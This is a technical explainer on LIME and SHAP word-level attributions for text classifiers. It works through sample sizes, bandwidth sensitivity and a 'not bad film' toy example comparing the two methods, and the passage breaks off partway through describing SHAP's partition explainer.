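# LIME and SHAP as word-level explanations of text classifiers: assumptions, instability and sample size

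## Word importance scores and the sample sizes behind them

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining the output of a trained machine-learning model. On text, both give each word a number for how far it raised or lowered the model's output, which they calculate by removing words and rerunning the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) a year later. In their general form, neither method needs access to the model's internals, so the same procedure works on a simple word-counting classifier and on a large neural network. Both are still widely used, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME has remained popular despite documented instability across repeated runs.

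### What a classifier returns and what an attribution is

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each class. In *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example from the SHAP software's documentation, a neural network classifies film and television reviews. It gives the first review a probability of 0.076 for "negative" and 0.924 for "positive". The network processes the review as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word at one position in the text. Christoph Molnar points out in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that a large language model is also a text classifier, whose classes are the tokens that could come next, about 200,000 of them for GPT-5.

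An attribution is the number an explanation method assigns to a word or token for one prediction. It is positive if the word pushes the prediction towards the class being explained and negative if it pushes the prediction away. For the review above, the probability of "positive" is 0.437 with every token masked (SHAP's starting point, or base value) and 0.924 for the full text. The attributions add up to the difference, 0.487. One occurrence of "good" has by far the largest attribution, +0.268.

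That prediction looks like a mistake. The reviewer complains of cheap cardboard sets and stilted dialogue, and the "good" that counts for so much comes from a remark that other people think *Babylon 5* is good science fiction. The probability of 0.924 doesn't reveal this problem, but the attributions identify the word. They also show that a score applies to one occurrence of a word, not to the word in general. An earlier "good" in the same review and the word before it have a combined score of only +0.058.

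A word's attribution also depends on the class. SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example* applies a six-emotion classifier to a short text whose writer says they didn't feel humiliated. The word "humiliated" gets +0.855 towards sadness and −0.395 towards joy. The classifier gives sadness a score of 0.996, and the token "didn", which marks the negation, gets only +0.009.

### One explanation and an average over many

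Each of these numbers describes one prediction. The LIME paper states that a word that matters for one text may not matter to the model overall, and vice versa. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a position paper from the same year, explains that this is because a flexible model may use the same word differently depending on the words around it.

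*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows in a small experiment how misleading the explanation of a single text can be. The classifier distinguished posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every trial. The authors considered these words relevant and thought they made the model look credible, although the last two look more like a person's name and an internet provider than cryptography terms. For another post, LIME selected uninformative words. Someone who saw only the first explanation would have thought better of the model than someone who saw only the second.

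So people average. If a word occurs in m texts of a test set and its attributions there are a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, its average word importance is

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m

and a list of words sorted by this figure serves as a description of what the model relies on. The test sets behind such lists can be tiny. The emotion example averages over three texts, with a note that a better summary would need a larger portion of the dataset, and the sentiment example uses 20 reviews.

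Papers also differ in how they aggregate a word's scores. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) takes the mean of the absolute values, which measures the strength of a word's effect but not its direction. A signed mean keeps the direction, but a word with strong positive and negative scores can average out near zero. Some papers sum the scores instead of averaging them. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns against this because each score contains some noise, so a frequent but irrelevant word such as "the" can get a high total from noise alone. *TopEx* (2023) adds the scores of a word's tokens, then sums the absolute values over the texts and optionally divides by the word's count to remove the effect of frequency. Two published rankings of "important words" for the same model can therefore differ only because they aggregate scores differently.

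### The 20 Newsgroups case

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues argued for word scores with an example from the 20 Newsgroups dataset, which holds about 18,000 posts to internet discussion groups on 20 topics. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, to distinguish posts on atheism from posts on Christianity by single words. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly.

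LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

The test accuracy could not have revealed any of this, because the test posts had the same headers. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) describes a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) that reached 92.4% accuracy on the same two groups. "Posting" occurred in almost 20% of the test texts, and only two of those came from the Christian group. The blog post also checks the explanation against the model. For one message, the forest gave atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME attributed 0.14 of it to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP".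 Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as the two scores predicted.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class to see how much the header words mattered outside the dataset. They used these pages to compare the original classifier with one trained after they removed many of the suspect words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on outside web pages |
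|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned texts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the original classifier, which was the worse one on the web pages and did little better than chance there. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no training in machine learning mostly chose the better classifier after looking at explanations of a few predictions. In a further experiment, such workers marked words for deletion over three rounds, spending under four minutes on each. The retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

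Word scores are appealing because they reveal problems that an accuracy figure hides, in a form a layman can act on. But here the explanation only pointed to a possible problem. Counting "Posting" in the training texts showed where the problem came from, and the web pages showed how much it hurt the classifier's performance.

Evidence that does not depend on LIME supports the same conclusion. Developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, trained a naive Bayes classifier on four of the newsgroups and read its most informative words directly from the model. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, from scikit-learn, reports that the classifier's F-score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.88 to 0.77 when they removed headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test posts. They still warn users that this material can make the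 task "too easy".

### Four different sample sizes

When someone says that a word's importance rests on a large sample, they could mean any of four things.

| Symbol | What it counts | Error that a small value causes |
|---|---|---|
| n | Perturbed texts (copies of the text with some words deleted or masked) behind one explanation | The attributions change when someone reruns the explanation with a new random seed. |
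| m | Test texts that contain a given word | The word's average reflects the few texts in which it happens to occur. |
| b | Examples in the background set, from which some SHAP variants fill in absent features | The attributions depend on which examples the random draw happened to pick. |
| N | Training texts | The model itself learns accidental patterns, which even a perfect explanation would then show. |

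The sample sizes are easy to confuse because authors reuse the same letters for different quantities. Ribeiro and colleagues use N for the number of perturbed texts, which they set to 5,000 in one place and 15,000 in another. Elsewhere, N is the number of cases being explained.

The explanation relies on a sample of n perturbed texts because there are too many combinations of words to try them all. A text with d distinct words has 2ᵈ versions in which each word is either present or absent. Posts in scikit-learn's four-newsgroup example have 159 distinct words on average. A post with that many has about 7 × 10⁴⁷ versions, and LIME with n = 5,000 samples a tiny fraction of them. Each sampled version requires a run of the model. According to Molnar, estimating Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates, takes a couple of hundred calls or more for a single output token of a language model.

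The best evidence on b comes from hospital records. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care. They then explained its predictions for the same patients repeatedly, changing only the background set, with 100 random draws at each size. Increasing the background set from 100 patients, the number that SHAP's documentation suggested, to 1,000 cut the variance of the scores for age, summed over all the patients, from 153 to 11. The ranking of the variables stabilized more slowly. On a measure of exact order where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between draws rose only from 0.43 to 0.64, and variables in the middle of the ranking varied more in position than those at the top and bottom. I expect larger background sets to make explanations of text classifiers more stable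 too, but the size of the improvement may differ.

Many text explanations do not use b. In the two SHAP examples above, the software replaces absent tokens with a mask, so it needs no background set. b is needed when the classifier takes a vector of word counts or similar features and the explainer fills in absent features from other texts.

Unlike the other three, N affects the model before any explanation begins. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tried to separate the effects of training and explanation, again using tabular data rather than text. They retrained the model with different random seeds while holding the explainer's settings fixed, then held the model fixed while drawing new background sets of 100. On their smaller datasets (392 and 988 rows), retraining generally changed the explanations more. On the larger ones (about 45,000 rows), the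 explainer's randomness changed them more. They could not fully control the random choice of which feature combinations the explainer tried, so some of the variation they attribute to the explainer comes from n rather than b. A larger n or b makes the explanation of a given model more stable, but it doesn't reduce the chance that another training run would have produced a model that behaves differently.

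A larger sample of any kind would not have fixed the newsgroup classifier either. "Posting" occurred in about a fifth of the test posts, so m was ample, and more posts from the same groups in the same period would presumably have contained the same kinds of headers.

### A toy classifier

Real classifiers have too many word combinations to list, so it is hard to tell whether an odd score comes from the model or the method. The following example uses an invented classifier with round numbers and a single text, "not bad film", whose three words allow eight combinations.

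| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| film | 0.5 |
| not, bad | 0.8 |
| not, film | 0.4 |
| bad, film | 0.1 |
| not, bad, film | 0.8 |

Adding the word "film" to any of the four combinations that lack it does not change the probability, so a sensible method should give "film" a score of zero, and any other score is an error of the method.

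The effects of "not" and "bad" depend on each other. Starting from no words, "not" alone lowers the probability by 0.1 and "bad" alone lowers it by 0.4. Together they raise it to 0.8, because the classifier treats "not bad" as praise. Adding their separate effects would instead lower it to 0.

So it isn't obvious what "bad" contributes. Removing it from the full text lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.4, which suggests that the word raises the probability by 0.4. But adding it to an empty text lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, which suggests the opposite effect, of the same size. The same problem occurs with real models. In their position paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a neural network that rated "This is not bad" as positive. Both "not" and "bad" got positive weights, although only the combination made the sentence positive. A method that returns one number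 per word has to combine such conflicting effects, and LIME and SHAP use different rules to do so.

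## How LIME scores a word

LIME deals with a word's conflicting effects by fitting a linear formula, the surrogate model, to the classifier's outputs on the perturbed texts. It assigns each word one number, its attribution, so that the attributions of the words still present in a perturbed text add up as closely as possible to the probability the classifier returns for that text.

### The procedure

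Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the procedure as LIME's software carried it out in October 2020. For a text with d distinct words, the steps are:

1. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely.
2. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each. If "good" occurs ten times and is one of the words picked, all ten go.
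3. Run the classifier on what is left and record y, the probability of the class being explained.
4. Give the perturbed text a weight π, which is smaller the more words it has lost.
5. After n perturbed texts, fit the surrogate model to the recorded probabilities by weighted ridge regression.
6. Report the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The default for n is 5,000. The surrogate model has no information about a perturbed text except which words are in it. If zⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 when it is absent, the surrogate's output is β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimize

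Σ π (y − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)² + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

where Σ runs over the n perturbed texts. The second term is the ridge penalty, which keeps the coefficients small. Its default strength is λ = 1, which makes little difference next to a sum over 5,000 texts, so Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis ignores it.

The weight comes from the cosine distance between the list of zs for the perturbed text and the list for the full text, which is all ones. This distance depends only on how many words are missing:

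D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. LIME's code multiplies the distance by 100, so the default there is 25. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the LIME software, lists this value with 5,000 perturbed texts and 10 reported words.

In step 6, Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the explanation to K words, because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. They selected the K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitted the weights again using only those words. The second fit approximates the classifier's outputs without the discarded words, so a word's score can depend on which other words were selected.

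The random draw never produces the original text, because s is at least 1. According to the LIME package's documentation, the first row of the data passed to the fitting function should be the original text, but one row in 5,000 has hardly any influence. The draw produces the empty text with probability 1/d.

Deleting all occurrences of a word together gives the word one score for the whole text. According to the documentation of ELI5, another implementation, such a surrogate may not be able to approximate a classifier that uses a word at the beginning of a document but not at the end. ELI5 has an option that makes the surrogate depend on position, but this makes the scores noisier and requires more perturbed texts. DIANNA turns off LIME's bag-of-words setting by default, so each occurrence gets its own score. A LIME score may therefore apply to every occurrence of a word in one tool and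 to a single occurrence in another.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words a classifier uses, on classifiers whose workings they could read directly. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, so that no prediction used more than 10 words. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the words that the models used. The test was fairly easy because a short list of words was enough to describe each prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

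### How local the explanation is

The surrogate model is supposed to describe the classifier near the text in question, and the weights are what keeps it there. The formula above gives these values:

| Share of distinct words removed | Weight at ν = 0.25 (default) | Weight at ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.14 | below 0.0001 |
| 90% | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |

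With LIME's default settings, a text that has lost half its words gets half the weight of the original. LIME is equally likely to remove any number of words, so about half of the perturbed texts have lost more than half their words. For a long text, these contribute about 18% of the total weight, and the weighted average share of words removed is about 30%. A review with 30% of its vocabulary missing is often hard to read, and the classifier was probably trained on few texts like it.

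Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023), in *LIPEx*, tested how much perturbed texts far from the original affect LIME's result. They found LIME's top words for 100 randomly chosen texts, then recomputed them using only perturbed texts within a certain angle of the original. The angle depends on the share of words removed, with 45 degrees corresponding to half of them.

| Largest share of words removed | Average number of perturbed texts left |
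|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 2,383 |
| about 15% | 659 |
| about 4% | 138 |

The overlap between the two lists of top words fell rapidly as the limit tightened. Zhu and colleagues conclude that perturbed texts very far from the original strongly influence which words LIME selects. Their own method, LIPEx, fits all the classes at once, and its top words stayed largely the same under the same limit.

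In this experiment, excluding distant texts also shrinks the sample, and an explanation from 138 perturbed texts would be noisier than one from 5,000 even if distance didn't matter. Another of their experiments shows that sample size has some effect by itself. With no limit on distance, deleting LIME's top word changed the predicted class for 78% of newsgroup posts when n = 5,000 and 73% when n = 1,000. A cleaner test would draw 5,000 texts within each distance limit. Still, the weights alone make it plausible that distant texts matter, since the default bandwidth does little to exclude them.

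Other implementations define "local" differently. By default, ELI5 uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight, which is 0.71 for a text that has lost half its words and 0.32 for one that has lost 90%. Interpreto, a newer library, generates 100 perturbed texts by default with a perturbation probability of 0.5. If it removes each word independently with that probability, nearly all perturbed versions of a long text will lose about half their words, so almost none will be close to the original.

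### What the scores converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as n grows, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. These values are what LIME estimates, without the sampling noise. The section on instability covers how large n must be. All the results below leave out the ridge penalty and the selection of K words, so they describe a version of LIME that scores every word in the text.

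The general formula is long, but it becomes simple for a long text and a very wide bandwidth, at which all perturbed texts have equal weight. The coefficient of word j is then approximately

3 × (average output when word j is present − the same average taken over all the words)

LIME gives a word a high score if the classifier's output tends to be higher when that word survives the deletions than when a typical word does. This comparison averages over texts missing anywhere from one word to nearly all of them, so the score does not measure the effect of deleting only that word from the full text.

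The limits are also linear in the model, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, a word's LIME score is the sum of its scores for the two functions. For example, the LIME explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. This holds at any bandwidth and lets us work out a complicated model's scores from those of its simple parts.

The simplest case is a classifier that outputs 1 if a given word is present and 0 otherwise. The surrogate model can reproduce this classifier perfectly, so LIME gives that word a coefficient of exactly 1 and every other word 0, whatever the bandwidth.

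Suppose a model outputs 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Mardaoui and Garreau's exact formula gives the p words equal scores, and with a wide bandwidth and a long text each score is about 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)). That is 0.5 each for two words, 0.3 for three and 0.2 for four. Deleting any one of the four words from the original text would change the output from 1 to 0, but each word scores only 0.2 because most perturbed texts are already missing at least one of the others.

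*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tested LIME on several classifiers, including one that labelled a review positive if it contained both "not" and "bad", or if it contained "good". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "not" and "bad" the same positive score, "good" a higher one and the other words scores near zero. This agrees with the formulas, which give about 0.7 for "good" and 0.2 each for "not" and "bad" when the bandwidth is wide and the text is long. Deleting any single word from that review would not have changed the label, since either condition is enough. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a rule of the same form on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using 100 runs at the default settings, and the scores matched their predictions.

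Their last result concerns linear models that use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a common way to turn a text into numbers. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text but rare in the collection. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyze, it starts as

(occurrences in the text) × (log((N + 1) / (N_w + 1)) + 1)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and N_w the number that contain the word. The values for a text are then rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. A linear model multiplies each value by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. For such a model, the LIME score of a word is

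about 1.36 × the model's coefficient × the word's TF-IDF value

The factor of 1.36 comes from the rescaling. When LIME deletes words, the TF-IDF values of the remaining words rise, so each seems to contribute more in the perturbed texts than in the original. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the ranking, but the scores overstate each word's contribution to the output for the original text by about a third.

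The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, a text with many distinct words and no single word that dominates the TF-IDF values. In experiments on Yelp reviews, the formula also matched LIME's scores well at the default bandwidth, but at a bandwidth of ν = 0.05 it predicted scores that were too large. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that this error comes from the infinite-bandwidth assumption and perhaps from the ridge penalty, which is no longer negligible when most weights are tiny.

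Even for a classifier as simple as logistic regression, the factor of 1.36 also does not carry over directly to probabilities. Logistic regression is linear in its raw score (the logit), but LIME normally explains the probability, which is a curved function of that score. Interpreto avoids this problem for logistic regression by explaining logits by default.

### The toy example

The text "not bad film" is short enough to calculate LIME's limits by hand. This example uses equal weights for now. LIME removes s = 1, 2 or 3 words with equal probability, so a third of the perturbed texts are empty. Each of the six texts with one or two words left makes up a ninth of the sample, and the original text does not appear in it.

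When a text has exactly three distinct words and the weights are equal, the presence of one word is uncorrelated with the presence of another. Each word's coefficient is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it.

| Word | Average with the word | Average without it | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.53 | 0.37 | +0.17 |
| bad | 0.33 | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| film | 0.33 | 0.47 | −0.13 |

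The classifier does not use "film", so the word should score zero, but LIME gives it the same score as "bad", which the classifier does use. Increasing the number of perturbed texts, n, would not help, because LIME's scores approach these values as n grows.

The error arises because LIME never samples the original text, "not bad film". The classifier returns 0.8 for only two of the eight possible texts, this one and "not bad". Sampling "not bad" raises the average for texts without "film", but nothing similarly raises the average for texts with it. If s could also be 0, with all four values equally likely, the same regression would give "film" exactly 0, "not" +0.30 and "bad" 0.

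Earlier work proved that LIME for tabular data gives a score of zero to any feature that the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau report that they could not prove the same for text. The toy example shows that the claim is false for their version of the procedure.

The error shrinks quickly as texts get longer. The toy classifier's output is

0.5 − 0.1 (if "not" is present) − 0.4 (if "bad" is present) + 0.8 (if both are)

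LIME's scores are linear in the classifier's output, so they are the sum of its scores for these four parts. The constant contributes nothing and each single-word part contributes only to its own word, so the whole score of "film" comes from the last part. If we add words that the classifier ignores until the text has d distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula with equal weights gives every ignored word a score of −0.8 / (d(d − 1)).

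| Distinct words in the text | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.167 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| 10 | +0.291 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| 30 | +0.299 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Leaving out the original matters less for a longer text, because the original is only one of many texts that contain both "not" and "bad". The error is too small to notice in a review of ordinary length, but it could matter for headlines, search queries or short messages.

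The table also shows the score of "bad" going to zero along with that of "film". Zero is correct for "film", but for "bad" it arises only because the word's harmful effect without "not" and its helpful effect with "not" happen to cancel out. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell a word that has no effect on the model's output from one that has two opposite effects, and length does not fix this.

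A poor fit gives some warning that the word scores may be unreliable. At three words, the surrogate model predicts 0.36 for the full text, where the classifier returns 0.80, and it accounts for only about a third of the variance in the outputs (R² = 0.34). Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed texts and showing the result to the user. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists poor fidelity to the original model as one of LIME's five main problems and attributes it partly to badly chosen perturbed texts and partly to surrogates that are too simple. The toy example has both faults. Adding the original text would correct the score of "film", but one number for "bad" can't describe both of its effects, whichever perturbed texts are used.

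### How the bandwidth can change a word's sign

The default bandwidth gives a different answer for the same text and the same classifier.

| Word | Equal weights | Default bandwidth (ν = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| not | +0.17 | +0.37 |
| bad | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| film | −0.13 | −0.14 |

"Bad" now counts in favour of "positive". At the default bandwidth, LIME gives most of the weight to texts missing only one word. Most of these still contain "not", so "bad" appears mainly as part of "not bad". At equal weights, "not" is missing more often and "bad" shows its usual negative effect. Even if the text were padded to a great length, "bad" would score about +0.11 at the default bandwidth and 0 at equal weights.

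Both signs are valid because the two settings measure different things. A narrow bandwidth measures how words matter when most of the text is intact, and a wide one measures how they matter across all degrees of deletion. But a reader who sees "bad" listed with a positive score can't tell from the explanation which of these the score measures.

Mardaoui and Garreau found the same effect outside toy examples. They explained one prediction repeatedly, changing only the bandwidth ν, and the word "came" had a negative score when ν was about 0.1 and a positive score when it was above 0.2. The default bandwidth gives a positive score, but they find that default unsatisfactory in many respects and know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

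Narrowing the bandwidth is not a safe fix either. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a version of LIME for tabular data and found problems at both extremes. If the bandwidth is very large, the surrogate has to describe the model everywhere, and a linear formula can't do that for a complicated model. If it is very small, only near-copies of the original carry any weight, so the fit has almost no variation to learn from. They also proved that a feature the model relies on can get a score of zero at some bandwidths in between. Their proof depends on how LIME divides numerical features into ranges, so it does not apply directly to text.

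Some explanations are less sensitive to the bandwidth ν. When Mardaoui and Garreau explained their "food", "about" and "everything" rule at ν = 0.05 and ν = 0.35, the scores changed slightly and the order of the words stayed the same. In that rule, adding a word can never lower the output. In the toy example, adding "bad" raises the output in some texts and lowers it in others, and the bandwidth determines how much each kind of text counts.

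## How SHAP scores a word

SHAP starts from an empty text, adds the words one at a time in some order and records how much each word changes the classifier's output. A word's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders, with no bandwidth to choose. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members.

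Researchers used Shapley values to explain models before SHAP. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all return the same kind of explanation, a base value plus one number per feature. They then proved that the only explanation of this kind with three properties they considered desirable is the one whose numbers are the Shapley values.

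### The Shapley value

For a text with d words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum Σ runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are available. The next section compares several ways to define v(S) for text. The toy example deletes the other words.

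The first bracket is the share of all d! word orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For a three-word text, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/3 when S contains both other words, and 1/6 for each of the two possible sets S that contain one other word. The second bracket is the change in output when word i is added to the words in S.

The text "not bad film" has six possible orders:

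| Order of adding the words | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" | Change from "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP score) | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.3, the difference between the output for the full text (0.8) and for the empty text (0.5). The scores add up to this difference for any text and any classifier, because the changes in each order do. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

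Another of their properties, consistency, requires that a word's score not fall if the classifier changes so that the word's effect grows or stays the same, whichever other words are present. The remaining property, missingness, gives a score of zero to any feature missing from the input. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In the toy example with equal weights, LIME's surrogate model predicts 0.36 for the full text instead of 0.8.

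*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses a more traditional list of properties. A word that never changes the output gets zero, as "film" does. Two words with the same effect in every combination get the same score. If a classifier is the sum of two functions, a word's score is the sum of its scores for the two, a property called additivity. Only the Shapley value divides up the whole difference and satisfies all three properties.

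Additivity is the least obvious of these requirements, and Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who regard it mainly as a mathematical convenience. Without it, another possible rule would give zero to every word without an effect and divide the total equally among the rest, so "not" and "bad" would each get +0.15. That rule would be useless for a linear model because it would hide which coefficients matter. This is a good reason to want additivity, but it comes from models whose features act separately, and "not" and "bad" interact.

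Additivity also explains why "bad" scores zero. Each word's score is its separate effect plus half of the joint effect of 0.8. The separate effect of "bad" is −0.4, so its score is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0.

### What a score of zero means

"Bad" has the same SHAP score as "film", yet deleting "bad" from the text lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.4, while deleting "film" changes nothing. Here are the scores from each method side by side:

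| Word | SHAP | Drop when only this word is deleted | LIME, equal weights | LIME, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.17 | +0.37 |
| bad | 0 | +0.4 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| film | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.14 |

The deletion column shows whether this prediction depends on "bad". SHAP divides the change from 0.5 to 0.8 among the words, giving equal weight to every order in which they can be added. LIME takes its scores from the linear formula that best fits the classifier's outputs on a weighted set of shortened texts. All three are reasonable ways to examine a classifier, but only the deletion column shows what a single edit to this text would do.

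A SHAP score of zero does not show that the classifier ignores a word. "Film" and "bad" both score zero, but adding "film" changes the classifier's output by zero in all six orders, while adding "bad" changes it by +0.4 in three orders and −0.4 in the other three. Reporting the spread of these changes, or the effect of deleting the word, alongside the average would show the difference.

Deletion can also miss words that determine the label. In Lopardo and Garreau's test, where either "good" or the pair "not" and "bad" was enough for a positive label, all three words get a deletion score of zero even though the label depends entirely on them. Their Shapley values are 2/3 for "good" and 1/6 each for "not" and "bad", close to LIME's 0.7 and 0.2 for a long text with a wide bandwidth. Averaging over orders gives all three words credit because each is, in some orders, the word that first makes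 the label positive.

Neither approach reveals an interaction. Take a second toy classifier that returns 0.8 whenever "not" is present and 0.5 otherwise. For "not bad film", its SHAP scores are again +0.3, 0 and 0, identical to those of the original. But this classifier ignores "bad", while the original does not. It returns 0.8 for "not film", where the original returns 0.4. Telling the two classifiers apart would take at least one more number, for the joint effect of "not" and "bad".

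In a more general example from Kumar and colleagues, a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets the same share of the output, 1/d, even when one value is far larger than the others. Similarly, if a text classifier outputs 1 only when p particular words are all present, SHAP gives each word 1/p, so four required words score 0.25 each. A low score can therefore mean either that a word matters little or that it is one of many required words.

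SHAP scores also depend on the scale of the classifier's output. *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, an example in SHAP's documentation, converts probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before explaining them. On that scale, the scores for the toy classifier are +1.59 for "not", −0.20 for "bad" and 0 for "film". "Bad" is now slightly negative because moving from 0.5 down to 0.1 is a larger step in log-odds than moving from 0.4 up to 0.8. Two SHAP explanations of the same prediction can therefore give a word different signs, even without sampling error, if one explains probabilities and the other log-odds.

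SHAP scores are easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents, but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Approximating the average

The toy example needs eight runs of the classifier, one for each combination of words. An exact answer for a text of d tokens needs 2ᵈ runs, so 16 tokens take 65,536 runs and 17 take 131,072. Older code for the SHAP library's exact explainer limits runs to 100,000 by default, which is enough for 16 tokens but not for 17. The R function *permshap* calculates exact values for up to 8 features by default. For more features, it samples orders until the scores are precise enough and reports standard errors.

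Sampling orders is the most direct approximation. Each sampled order takes d + 1 runs, from the empty text to the full one, and gives one change for every word, so 500 runs cover about five orders of a 100-token text. Any single order gives "bad" either +0.4 or −0.4, while the correct value is 0, so scores from a small sample can be far off and will vary with the random seed. Checking the total does not reveal these errors, because the changes in each order add up to the right difference and so the scores do too.

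KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses LIME's approach of fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for perturbed texts. They worked out which weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A perturbed text with k of the d words left must have the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. There must be no ridge penalty. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, which in practice means that the regression has to match the classifier exactly on both.

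For three words, SHAP gives the same weight to all six texts between the original and the empty text. LIME with equal weights also counts these six equally, but the original has hardly any influence because it is only one of the 5,000 texts LIME fits by default, and LIME doesn't require the surrogate model to match the output for the empty text. Requiring an exact match for both the original and the empty text is enough to change the scores from +0.17, −0.13 and −0.13 to the Shapley values +0.3, 0 and 0.

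For longer texts the weights differ a great deal. The table compares the total weight of all texts of a given length, with the total for texts missing one word set to 1:

| Words left out of 100 | KernelSHAP | LIME, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

KernelSHAP gives texts reduced to a single word as much weight as texts missing a single word, because SHAP averages over the orders in which words can be added, and a word is as likely to come first as last. SHAP explains one prediction at a time, but it is not local in LIME's sense, because the classifier's behaviour on texts with few words left counts as much as its behaviour on texts close to the original.

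KernelSHAP also has to sample the perturbed texts when the number of runs is limited. Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs than sampling separately for each feature, because every run helps to estimate all the scores.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) trains a model to predict Shapley values for text classifiers. The predicted values were more faithful to the classifier than those from KernelSHAP run with little compute, but less faithful than those from methods that use more compute.

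### The hierarchical explainer for text

The SHAP library's partition explainer, its usual method for text, saves runs by grouping neighbouring tokens. It arranges the text in a tree, with tokens joined into phrases and phrases into longer stretches. SHAP's *_partition.py*, an older copy of the code, shows how it then works down the tree:

1. Run the classifier on the fully masked text and on the full text.
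2. Split the text into two parts and run the classifier on each part alone. This is enough to calculate the Shapley value of each part.
3. Split each part again, once with the other part masked and once with it present, and average the results.
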